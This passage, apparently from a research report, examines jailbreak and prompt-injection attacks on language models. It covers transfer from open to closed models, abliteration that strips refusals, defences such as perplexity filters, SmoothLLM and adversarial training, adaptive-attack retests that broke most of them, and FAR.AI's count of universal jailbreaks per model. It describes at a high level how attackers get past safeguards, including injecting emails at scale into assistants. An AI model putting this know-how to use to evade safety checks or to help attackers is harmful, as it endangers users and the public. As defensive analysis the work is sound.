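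A company can see the prompts sent to its model but not how they were made. If an attacker spends a week refining a readable prompt on a downloaded model and then sends it to Claude once, Anthropic sees only a single prompt that a person could have written unaided. A gibberish suffix is easier to recognise, but the company can't tell from the string whether the attacker used gradients on Vicuna or random search on GPT-4. The company may also miss the most successful attacks, because investigators have less evidence when a model complies without triggering an alarm. A company that does find a working string has good reason not to publish it.

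The lack of reported cases is still some evidence against widespread use of gibberish suffixes. Zou and colleagues published their code in 2023, and gibberish is easy to notice in a log, so a company would probably know if thousands of customers were sending it. Occasional use by a handful of careful attackers could easily go unreported.

### Downloading a model that doesn't refuse

Many people who want forbidden answers don't need to break a closed model, because they can run an open one with its refusals removed. Someone with the weights can suppress the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues identified and share the altered copy. People call this abliteration. In October 2026, CBS News searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, for "abliterated" and found more than 8,000 models. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told CBS News that every open-weight model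 has an abliterated version.

The count does show how little effort this option takes. The user needs no suffix, no surrogate and no account that a company could close, and one altered copy answers every request, whereas a jailbreak may work on one request and fail on the next. The count doesn't show how many people use these models or why. It probably includes many variants of the same few originals, and some users just want a model that doesn't refuse harmless requests.

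Abliteration removes a model's refusals but doesn't add knowledge or skill, so a closed model is still worth attacking if it can do something that no open model can. Closed models may also appeal to attackers whose hardware can't run a large open model, although they could rent a computer that can.

### How the gap between open and closed models changes the incentive

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind closed ones. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January and an open model matches it in May, anyone who wants to misuse that ability has to get past the closed model's safeguards only until May. After that, they can run an altered copy of the open model instead. If the gap were two years, the closed model would remain the only source of that ability for two years.

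If closed models gain dangerous abilities at a steady rate, the number that only they have is

abilities found only in closed models = new abilities per month × gap in months

If closed models gain one new ability per month, they have four abilities that open models lack when the gap is four months, and 24 when it is two years. Transfer from open models is most useful to attackers when this number is large, because open models are then useful mainly for building attacks on more capable closed models. When the gap is small, an open model can often do the harmful task itself.

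The number doesn't fall to zero unless the gap does. The abilities that remain are the newest, which are the ones defenders know least about. Faster progress would raise the number, since four months would then cover more new abilities. The average gap can also mislead, because models don't improve evenly. Moonshot says its Kimi K3 trails the best closed models overall but beats some of them at certain tasks, such as rebuilding software from scratch. For a particular kind of misuse, the gap could be much longer than four months, or there could be no gap.

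A wide capability gap may also make transfer harder. Angell and colleagues found that attacks transferred fairly reliably between models with similar representations, and a much weaker open model may represent text differently from the closed target. If so, attackers will tend to have good surrogates when the gap is narrow, which is when they need them least. This is a guess, since the experiments included no closed models, and the 2023 suffixes worked on GPT-3.5 despite coming from much weaker models.

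Prompt injection is a clear exception to this reasoning. Someone who wants to hijack a stranger's email assistant has to fool the model that runs it, and an abliterated model of their own is no substitute, however capable. They could test the attack on the same product through their own account, but the company might notice, whereas they can test it on an open-weight surrogate in private.

A low success rate may also be enough for this attacker. Hofer and colleagues' strings worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude, which makes them nearly useless to someone who wants an answer to one forbidden question. But if a string worked even 1% of the time, an attacker who sent it to 10,000 people's assistants could expect to hijack about 100 of them.

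## Which defences were developed on open models, and do they hold?

Researchers have used open models to build filters that catch gibberish suffixes, ways of scrambling prompts so that suffixes stop working, and training methods that make models harder to attack. Many of these defences work well against ordinary GCG suffixes, but most of those retested with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack to get around it, have failed.

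The defences need different levels of access to the model they protect.

| Defence | What it does | Access needed to the protected model |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Rejects improbable text | None |
| Paraphrasing | Has another model reword the prompt | None |
| Draft-model screening | Tries the prompt on a small model first | None |
| SmoothLLM | Answers several altered copies of the prompt | Sending prompts and reading answers |
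| Retokenisation | Splits the prompt into smaller tokens | Control of the tokenizer |
| Adversarial training, circuit breakers, Meta SecAlign | Change how the model behaves | Weights |

### Filtering out improbable text

Gibberish is easy to recognise because a language model finds it hard to predict. Perplexity measures this difficulty. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) gives the usual formula:

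perplexity = exp(−average of log p(token, given the tokens before it))

Suppose a request has four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2. The formula gives a perplexity of about 4.5, so the model was as uncertain as if it had chosen among 4.5 equally likely tokens each time. Four tokens of gibberish might have probabilities of 0.001, 0.0001, 0.002 and 0.0005, which give a perplexity of about 1,800. Appending the gibberish to the request produces a prompt with a perplexity of about 89. A filter with a threshold of 100 would pass this prompt if it scored all eight tokens together, but would catch it if it scored four at a time.

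Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, proposed a perplexity filter a month after Zou and colleagues published GCG. They scored prompts with GPT-2, which is free to download, so a company could put the filter in front of any model. A simple threshold flagged too many harmless prompts, so they trained a small classifier on each prompt's perplexity and length. This fixed the false alarms and caught most of the attacks in their test.

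Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a perplexity filter on five open chatbots, using each chatbot's own probabilities. They set the threshold at the perplexity of the most improbable AdvBench request, so harmful requests without a suffix would pass. The filter let through 1% of GCG prompts on ChatGLM-6B and none on the other four models. But it flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions, or 9% when it checked ten tokens at a time. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to discard that many honest requests, and suggested sending flagged prompts to a further check instead.

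Honest users trigger these filters easily. According to *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137, but misspelling the last word as "goodd" raises it to 1,045. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns of the same problem with code, web addresses and mathematics.

Jain and colleagues also added a penalty for improbable text to GCG's loss, as an attacker who knew about the filter might. It proved difficult to lower the perplexity and jailbreak the model at the same time. As they increased the penalty, the success rate soon fell below that of the harmful requests with no suffix. An image optimiser would probably have managed both, because it has far more to adjust.

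This success depended on the high perplexity of the 2023 attacks. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes low perplexity as a de facto requirement for new attacks, and *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) reports suffixes with perplexities 1,000 to 10,000 times lower than GCG's. In the Gemini tests, a perplexity filter worked extremely well against machine-generated gibberish but poorly against readable attacks. The filter still blocks people who copy old suffixes, but it gives other attackers a reason to write readable prompts, which also seem to transfer better.

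### Scrambling the prompt

A GCG suffix is fragile because the search fits its exact tokens to a model. Jain and colleagues tried to break the suffix by having GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase each prompt. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model | GCG suffix | GCG suffix, after paraphrasing | No suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79 | 5 | 5 |
| Guanaco-7B | 96 | 33 | 31 |
| Alpaca-7B | 96 | 88 | 95 |

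Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It did little for Alpaca, which complied with almost every harmful request anyway. The small improvement came partly from GPT-3.5 refusing to paraphrase some requests. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary requests by 10% to 15% on a standard benchmark.

Jain and colleagues used GCG to make an open-model paraphraser reproduce an adversarial string intact. They expected this to be much harder without the paraphraser's weights, but left that question to others.

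They also tried splitting words into smaller tokens than usual, on the theory that a suffix depends on particular tokens. This cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 52%, but raised Vicuna's compliance with harmful requests that had no suffix from 6% to 11%. The model had apparently learned to refuse requests in their usual tokens, and refused less reliably when the same words were split differently.

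Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that changing 10% of the characters in a GCG suffix cut its success rate to below 1% on Vicuna and Llama-2. Their defence does the following:

1. Make several copies of the prompt and randomly change some characters in each.
2. Send every copy to the model.
3. Count how many of the answers comply with a harmful request.
4. Return one of the answers that agree with the majority.

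The defence alters the whole prompt because it can't detect whether there is a suffix or where one begins. It requires only sending prompts and reading answers, so a company could use it with a closed model rented from another company. Most of the extra computation comes from having the model answer each prompt several times.

The vote helps only if the random changes break the attack in more than half of the copies. Suppose they break a suffix in 80% of copies, independently of each other. The model will then refuse most of the copies about 94% of the time if there are five, and about 99% of the time if there are eleven. But if a readable jailbreak still works in 80% of copies, the model will refuse most of five copies only 6% of the time. It would do better to answer a single altered copy, which it would refuse 20% of the time.

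Robey and colleagues report that SmoothLLM, which changes characters in the prompt, gave the best protection then available against four attacks, including GCG and PAIR, and withstood versions of GCG adapted to it. Several of them had helped to invent PAIR, which uses readable prompts. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes changing characters as effective against GCG but only moderately effective against PAIR, and says it harms ordinary answers too much to justify the protection gained. The paper's own method changes the wording while keeping the meaning.

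Researchers still use both defences as a minimum test for new attacks. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026), for example, tests its attack against a GPT-2 perplexity filter and a six-copy version of SmoothLLM.

### Training a model to resist

Filters and scrambling leave the model as vulnerable as before. In adversarial training, developers instead create attacks during training and teach the model to handle them. This is the standard defence for image classifiers, for which a few gradient steps are enough to create an attack. Creating new text attacks throughout training takes far more computation.

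Jain and colleagues tried to save this effort by training on harmful prompts that people had already written. They mixed these prompts, paired with refusals, into Alpaca's training data. The model's compliance with harmful requests fell from 95% to 89%, but the training gave almost no protection against GCG's optimised prompts, which still succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 96% before.

*HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of 18 attack methods and 33 models, introduced a defence that trains a model on optimised attacks. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) gives its full name as Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense, or R2D2. R2D2 maintains a pool of GCG suffixes and keeps optimising them against the model during training, instead of starting each search afresh. The researchers applied it to a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and reported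 the best robustness to GCG at the time.

That robustness did not extend to other attacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues later jailbroke R2D2 on all 50 of their test requests. They combined a handwritten prompt with random search, the same method they had used on GPT-4o. Adversarial training tends to protect a model against the kind of attack used in training, which for R2D2 was a suffix found using gradients.

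Latent adversarial training takes less computation to create attacks because it alters the model's internal activations instead of its text. Activations can change gradually, like the pixels of an image, so a few gradient steps are enough to find an attack. The model then learns to refuse even when its activations are pushed towards compliance. This could protect against many attacks at once, because every jailbreak must change the activations to work. But the training may focus largely on changes that no prompt could cause, and miss some that a prompt can.

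Andy Zou and colleagues, including Andriushchenko, proposed circuit breakers in 2024. They trained Mistral and Llama models to replace the internal states that normally lead to harmful output with unrelated ones, while keeping the states for harmless requests the same. If a jailbreak gets the model to start a harmful answer, it should break down partway. In principle, this works for any prompt, because the training targets the harmful answer rather than the attack.

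Meta SecAlign is a defence against prompt injection. Its developers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on pairs of answers to text containing an injected instruction. In each pair, the preferred answer follows the user's request and the other follows the injection. The developers reported that the standard attacks in AgentDojo, the simulated office that Hofer and colleagues later used, succeeded 2% of the time.

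All these methods change the weights, so university researchers depended on open models to develop them.

### Twelve defences retested

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported near-zero attack success rates. The team included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They argued that the original tests had used either fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose searches such as GCG, without adapting them to the defence. They chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence, ran it with plenty of computing power, and checked the successes by hand.

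They used four kinds of attacker:

- a gradient search, which was GCG
- a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which improves its attacks according to a score for each attempt
- an evolutionary search, in which a language model keeps rewriting the most promising attacks
- people competing for $20,000 in prizes

The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, against the six defences meant to stop a model from obeying an attack. RPO and circuit breakers protect against jailbreaks, and the other four against prompt injection. A dash means the researchers didn't report that combination.

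| Defence | How it works | Gradient search | Reinforcement learning | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Adds text, found by gradient search, that encourages refusal | 96 | 98 | – |
| Circuit breakers | Training | – | 100 | – |
| StruQ | Training | – | 100 | – |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | – | – | 96 |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | – | – | 99 |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | – | – | 95 |

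The rates for spotlighting and prompt sandwiching are for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other six defences try to detect attacks, and adaptive attackers got past them in most cases too. Some of these detectors also interfered with ordinary tasks. With one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of those tasks, compared with 74% without it.

Nasr and colleagues used gradient search on only one defence, where it did about as well as reinforcement learning, which is too little evidence to rank the two methods in general. But they consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable, and usually recommend attacks that work directly on text. In 2023, Jain and colleagues wondered whether better gradient optimisers would soon defeat their defences. Attacks written by language models defeated most of these newer defences instead.

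The researchers compared people with the evolutionary search on 29 prompt-injection scenarios that both had attempted. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, since up to 500 of them attempted each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

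The 100% for people also allows for many failed attempts. Against GPT-5 Mini with prompt sandwiching, only 0.2% to 0.3% of submitted attacks succeeded. At 0.2%, an attacker would need about 500 attempts on average. The defence still counts as broken because an attacker can keep trying until one works, but a company that can block an account after 50 suspicious messages might reasonably consider the defence a partial success.

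### Why the trained models failed

Nasr and colleagues blame the failure of circuit breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign on training with attacks prepared in advance. In image classification, models trained this way also failed against new attacks. Only training that kept optimising new attacks against the model as it was updated gave meaningful protection, and only against the type of attack used in training.

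R2D2 comes closer to this recommendation than the three defences in the retest because it updates its suffixes during training. Its failure against the attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues shows the remaining difficulty. A trainer can search for the worst-case alteration to an image because a fixed pixel limit defines which alterations are possible, but no similar limit defines the prompts an attacker might write.

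The results for Meta SecAlign show how misleading a fixed test can be. The next table compares AgentDojo's standard attack, which is the same every time, with the evolutionary search. None of the models had an extra defence around it.

| Model | Standard attack | Evolutionary search | Median attempts before first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta SecAlign (the same Llama after training) | 5% | 96% | 37 |
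| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

Training made Llama seven times safer against the standard attack. It made almost no difference to the final result of the search, though the attacker needed more than twice as many attempts. The median numbers of attempts leave out cases where the search never succeeded, so they slightly understate the effort needed against the stronger models. GPT-5 Mini did best on both tests, but it also looked much safer under the standard attack than it was. Nasr and colleagues expect that running the search several times would raise the 75% figure for GPT-5 Mini.

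Perplexity filters, SmoothLLM, R2D2 and latent adversarial training weren't among the twelve defences retested. The retest is a reason to be cautious about their original results, but it doesn't show how each would have done against the same attackers.

### Using transfer to detect attacks

If attacks carry over from one model to another, a defender can try each prompt on a model that doesn't matter before giving it to one that does. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, built a defence on this idea in May 2026. It protects a large model by first sending the prompt to a tiny one, called the draft model:

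1. The draft model writes 20 answers to the prompt.
2. Llama Guard 2, an open safety classifier, labels each answer safe or unsafe.
3. If more than 15% of the answers are unsafe (at least four of the 20), the system rejects the prompt.
4. Otherwise, the large model answers it as usual.

The draft models were OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M, with about 125 million and 135 million weights. They protected three open models, Llama-3-70B, Qwen1.5-72B and Phi-3-medium. The defence needs nothing from the protected model, so it would also work in front of a closed one.

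An attack can raise suspicion even if it only sometimes works on the draft model. Harmless prompts almost never produced an unsafe answer, so a few unsafe answers out of 20 were enough.

The defence rejected about 2% of harmless prompts, the same share as Llama Guard when it read only the prompt. A perplexity filter in the same test rejected 12%. Compared with the prompt-only guard, the better draft model reduced the rate of missed attacks by an average of 32.4%. The reduction was 57% for GCG prompts but only 7.74% for AutoDAN prompts, which are readable.

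Cai and colleagues show most detection rates only in a chart, but they state that the prompt-only guard caught 71.6% of AutoDAN prompts aimed at Llama-3-70B. The average improvement reported for AutoDAN would raise that to about 74%, or to 79% if the reported reductions are percentage points, which the paper doesn't make clear. Either way, the system would still miss at least a fifth of these attacks.

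Llama Guard can also check the large model's full answer. Draft screening missed 17.38% fewer attacks on average than this method, but the results varied so widely that it probably did worse in some cases. Its clearer advantage was speed, as it rejected attacks in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, while waiting for the full answer took up to 334 seconds on Qwen1.5-72B.

The draft model may not be detecting transferred attacks. OPT-125M is a plain text generator that wasn't trained to refuse, so it may write something harmful in reply to any harmful request, with or without a jailbreak. Cai and colleagues compared jailbreak prompts with harmless ones, but not with the same harmful requests without the jailbreak. The better results on GCG than on AutoDAN fit this explanation. A GCG prompt contains the harmful request in plain words, and a model that doesn't refuse can ignore the gibberish and answer it.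 AutoDAN puts the request inside a long story, which a tiny model may fail to follow.

This would make the experiment weaker evidence about transfer, but the defence could be just as useful. The small model's lack of safety training would even help, because it reveals what a prompt is asking for. Cai and colleagues argue that an adaptive attack would be difficult, but they didn't run one. Their results are therefore as preliminary as the near-zero rates that the twelve defences reported before the retest.

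### Is it enough to raise the attacker's costs?

Jain and colleagues disagree with Nasr and colleagues about what a defence has to achieve. Jain and colleagues argue that a defence is valuable if it greatly increases the computation an attack needs. GCG already takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on an image classifier, so a further increase could make the attack impractical. They also think it unrealistic to assume the attacker has the defence's weights, since many commercial systems keep theirs secret.

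Nasr and colleagues follow the usual practice in computer security and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. They accept that some systems are secure because breaking them would take more computation than anyone has, but they don't count a defence as secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day.

The better standard depends on the attacker. A defence that raises the number of attempts needed from 14 to 37 hardly matters if the attacker wants one dangerous answer and can try hundreds of times. Someone who sends the same injected email to 10,000 people's assistants, however, can't tailor it to each of them. If the standard attack worked as often as it did in AgentDojo, it would succeed against about 3,500 of those assistants if they all ran ordinary Llama, and about 500 if they all ran Meta SecAlign. But Meta SecAlign's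 weights are public, so this attacker could first use their own copy to search for a more effective email.

Several defences are worth having by the weaker standard. Perplexity filters and SmoothLLM make published gibberish suffixes nearly useless, which matters because anyone can copy those suffixes. Meta SecAlign makes the standard injections much less effective, and it completed 73% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 57% for the original Llama. None of the twelve retested defences met the stricter standard.

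None of these defences does much to stop someone who downloads a model and removes its refusals. Jain and colleagues gave this as a reason not to worry much about attackers who have the weights. The defences are useful when someone other than the attacker runs the model, whether it is open or closed.

Researchers didn't always need a model's weights to show that a defence fails. The evolutionary search broke Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini through their ordinary interfaces. But the reinforcement-learning attacks on RPO, circuit breakers and StruQ used the probabilities the defended model gave to the reply the attacker wanted, and companies that run closed models now often hide those probabilities.

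Open weights also let people test which part of a system stops attacks. Because Llama-3.3-70B and Meta SecAlign are both public, the researchers could run the same search on a model before and after one kind of training. Only OpenAI could make this comparison for GPT-5 Mini.

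## Have closed models become safer because of this research?

The best-defended closed models are much harder to jailbreak than they were in 2023, but outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from attacks built on open models. OpenAI and Google test their models against published attacks, though both could have run similar experiments on their own weights. Published research also hasn't been enough by itself, since combinations of well-known jailbreaks still worked on two of four leading closed models in July 2026.

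### Which links are documented?

Research on open models has made a closed model safer only if the closed model's developer used something from that research and doing so improved the model. The table grades these two steps separately. A step is "shown" if public documents establish it, "plausible" if it fits the evidence but other explanations do too, and "unsupported" if there is no public evidence for it.

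| Possible link | Did it happen? | Did it make closed models safer? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies blocked the suffixes published in 2023 | Plausible | Plausible, against copies of those strings |
| Companies test their models on published attacks | Shown | Plausible |
| A firm founded by authors of the 2023 paper tests closed models | Shown | Plausible |
| Authors of the 2023 paper took up roles at OpenAI and Anthropic | Shown | Unsupported |
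| Open models helped outsiders build a test of closed models | Shown | Unsupported so far |

No link is marked "shown" in the last column. A link would qualify only if a company trained or protected a model with and without the borrowed idea and published the difference.

### Fixes after the 2023 disclosure

Zou and colleagues told four companies about their suffixes shortly before publishing, but no company confirmed a specific fix, so the evidence for one is indirect. When GCG suffixes worked poorly on GPT-4, Meade and colleagues and Mehrotra and colleagues both suspected that OpenAI had acted against them, but neither team could check.

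Professional testers of closed models assume that this kind of patching happens. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study from the non-profit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected companies to have patched widely circulated prompts. This is informed opinion, not a record of any particular patch. It also suggests that patching has limits, since they expected the same trick to work again in new wording.

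Companies sometimes respond visibly to outside research. Google restricted its fine-tuning service about five months after Labunets and colleagues reported that attackers could exploit it. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI says it found that many leading models would try to persuade simulated users of harmful ideas, such as extremist ones, if simply asked to. After FAR.AI told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, newer versions of their models did this much less often, with drops of more than 50 percentage points in some cases. Neither case involved an attack transferred from an open model, and the companies may already have been working on the persuasion problem. Still, the two cases make it more plausible that the 2023 disclosure had some effect.

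### Published attacks in the companies' own tests

When OpenAI releases a model, it publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. The card for o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, gives results on four sets of jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2024). One of them, StrongReject, is an academic benchmark of common published attacks. The table shows safety scores, where 1 is best.

| Jailbreaks | GPT-4o | o1 |
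|---|---|---|
| Found in real ChatGPT conversations | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Publicly known, added to OpenAI's own test requests | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Written by human testers | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| StrongReject | 0.22 | 0.72 |

The StrongReject score is much lower because it counts only the most effective tenth of the techniques for each request. It is also the only one of the four scores that left much room for improvement, so OpenAI learned something from the academic benchmark that it didn't learn from its other tests. The score combines many techniques, so it doesn't measure how o1 handles adversarial suffixes in particular.

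OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* gives StrongReject scores of 0.97 and 0.96 for those two later reasoning models, and describes them as roughly on par with o1. The scores are not directly comparable with the earlier 0.72 because OpenAI had switched to a different measure.

Google has tested Gemini against TAP, a published academic attack that originally used the open model Vicuna to write readable prompts. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes tests that used TAP and two other automated attacks to write emails designed to make Gemini leak a user's secrets. Gemini 2.0 Flash resisted the other two attacks better than Gemini 1.5 Flash had. One of those two searches for effective random tokens, which makes it the most similar of the three to GCG. But TAP's success rate, already very high against 1.5 Flash, rose by 16.2% against 2.0 Flash. Google attributes this partly to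 the newer model's greater skill, which an attacker can use to write better attacks.

Google ran an attack that outsiders had developed with an open model and learned that its new model was more vulnerable to the attack than the old one. Whether Gemini became safer depends on what Google did next, which the test results don't show.

### From the 2023 paper to the companies

Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, who co-wrote the GCG paper, went on to found Gray Swan, a company that tests and protects AI systems. On the company's website, Zou, Wang and colleagues write in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that the GCG paper set off a "gold rush" of research on jailbreaks and defences, and that other researchers cited it more than 400 times in less than a year. Gray Swan has an interest in this account, but the citation count is easy to check, and many of the attacks and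 defences described above build on GCG or use it for comparison.

OpenAI lists Gray Swan among the organisations that tested o1. Gray Swan runs an online arena where members of the public try to jailbreak models, and OpenAI put o1 in it. The next table shows the percentage of submitted attempts that succeeded.

| Type of attempt | GPT-4o (approximate) | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | 3.5 | 6 |
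| Harmful text from an image and text | 4 | 5 |
| Malicious code | 6 | 5 |

By this measure, o1 was slightly worse than its predecessor on two of the three. OpenAI attributes this to o1 giving longer and more detailed answers once someone gets past its refusals, so more of its answers were serious enough to count. Here too, outside testing found a weakness that an improvement on a fixed benchmark might have hidden.

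Anthropic has used Gray Swan too. When it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published results from a prompt-injection test that Gray Swan had built and run. These tests give the companies information they would otherwise have had to gather themselves, so the tests plausibly led to safer models. But Gray Swan mainly offers them a crowd of skilled people who attack the closed model directly. Open-weight models helped Gray Swan mainly in the past, through the paper that made its founders well known.

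Two authors also took roles at the companies. Kolter joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and soon became chair of its safety committee, and Nicholas Carlini moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in 2025. These appointments show that the companies value this expertise, but they aren't evidence that any model became harder to attack. Carlini was a prominent researcher in the field long before GCG, so Anthropic might well have hired him anyway.

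### Could the companies have done it alone?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have the weights of their own models, so each can run GCG using gradients from the exact model it wants to protect. This is better than running it on a small open model such as Vicuna and hoping the results transfer.

At least one promising defence came from a company's work on its own models, without anyone else's weights. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether two of OpenAI's reasoning models resisted attacks better when they spent more computation on thinking before they answered. More thinking made a variety of attacks less successful, even though the models hadn't been trained to resist them. In many cases the success rate fell towards zero, although there were important exceptions.

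Some evidence from outside OpenAI supports the result. Cisco's *Proprietary problems*, a comparison of 15 closed models, reports that attacks spread over several messages succeeded almost 45 percentage points less often against Grok 4.1 Fast when its reasoning mode was on. But in the test by Hofer and colleagues, the reasoning version of a large Qwen model resisted transferred strings only slightly better than the ordinary version. The benefit evidently varies with the model and the attack.

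Even if the companies were able to do this work themselves, there are reasons to think open models changed what they did. Carlini and colleagues used open models for their June 2023 experiments, although several of them worked at Google DeepMind, which had large closed models. Researchers can publish results on open models in full, and anyone can repeat them. Nasr and colleagues, some of whom worked at these companies, relied on this when they retested twelve defences. A company that read their results in 2025 could avoid spending a year on a defence that fails.

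Publicity may also have helped. A company that finds a weakness in its own model can fix it slowly or not at all without the public knowing, but the *New York Times* covered Zou and colleagues' attack. Such coverage probably makes robustness a higher priority for companies, though they haven't published anything to confirm this.

### FAR.AI's test of public jailbreaks

In June and July 2026, Timm and colleagues ran the same jailbreaks against four companies' main closed models. They assembled 67 techniques, a few their own and the rest from papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers. Some techniques contain the harmful request, for example by hiding it in a document with gaps for the model to fill. Others give the model a persona, encode the text, or follow up on its first answer. Each attack combines several techniques, and more than 100 million combinations are possible.

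They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced tester had put together. The requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, they tried each attack on eight requests per area first, then on 24 if it had worked on at least half, and finally on all 72. They called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one area.

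| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Total | Cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The last two costs come from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). All the costs assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what a real attacker would pay.

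More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks were universal on Grok, compared with about 6% of the random ones. The expert relied only on knowing which public techniques tend to work, and hadn't tailored the attacks to Grok or any other model.

The previous Claude and GPT models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks. Grok 4.5 didn't consistently improve on Grok 4.3. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal for biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four areas, and random search found more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5 than on Grok 4.3.

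In a second ranking, from F5's *Capability is closing the open closed gap, security is not* (2026), Claude Fable 5 also entered at the top for security and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. F5 sells security products, as does Cisco, but it has no evident reason to favor either model.

### How much do the zeros prove?

Universal jailbreaks could still exist even though 1,000 random attempts found none. If 0.3% of the 100 million combinations worked, there would be 300,000 working jailbreaks, and a random sample of 1,000 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time. The expert's 500 failed attacks make such a large number less likely, because they used the techniques with the best record.

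The 75% threshold also hides partial successes. An attack that worked on half of the requests about explosives would not count, even though it might be enough for someone with only one question.

The automated judge makes the 75% threshold stricter than it looks. When Timm and colleagues compared it with human readers on 600 answers, it missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. At those rates, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fail to qualify. It would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. These figures are rough because the judge's errors vary between attacks, but the totals for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. The miss rate on Claude and GPT models is less certain because the 200 answers checked from them contained few successes.

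The test's biggest gap is that Timm and colleagues deliberately left out every attack that adjusts itself to the target's responses or internals, including GCG, because such searches take too many resources to run across so many requests. They note that these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, and one of their examples comes from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. Cisco found that persistence also helps attackers. Single-message attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% on GPT-5.4, but attacks over several messages succeeded 11.16% and 24.68% of the time, respectively. The models FAR.AI tested are newer and may do better.

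The leaderboard is therefore good evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI have largely dealt with ready-made public jailbreaks in these five areas, and that Google and xAI hadn't by July 2026. It didn't test adversarial suffixes, so it doesn't show how well any of these companies' models resist them.

### What the leaderboard can't say about origins

FAR.AI's collection of 67 techniques doesn't record whether each was first found on an open model or a closed one. Many probably came from people experimenting with ChatGPT, since the sources include forums where users swap prompts. A model might therefore resist all 67 without any help from research on open-weight models.

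Timm and colleagues suggest that the resistance came from more than a year of work on layered defences, in which separate systems check the prompt, the model's reasoning and the answer. Anthropic introduced such a system with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did so with ChatGPT Agent in July. Timm and colleagues don't trace these layers to experiments on open models, and they didn't test the models with the layers switched off.

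The differences between the companies are more informative. The same attacks produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks on two models and none on the other two, even though all four companies could read the same papers and had white-box access to their own models. So neither the published research nor white-box access was enough to make a model robust. The research may still have helped the companies that invested in using it.

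Open models' one clear role in the leaderboard was helping to build it. A jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote most of the harmful requests and helped write the marking schemes. Three other open models, Gemma 4, gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3.5, rated the more technical requests because closed models often refused to. FAR.AI gave the companies the full results before publishing. If Google or xAI uses the results to fix its models, open models will have helped make a closed model safer, though by doing work that closed models refused rather than by serving as surrogates.

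### The July 2026 dispute

Who benefits from open weights became a political question in July 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the trigger was Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration had been considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of copying American models through distillation.

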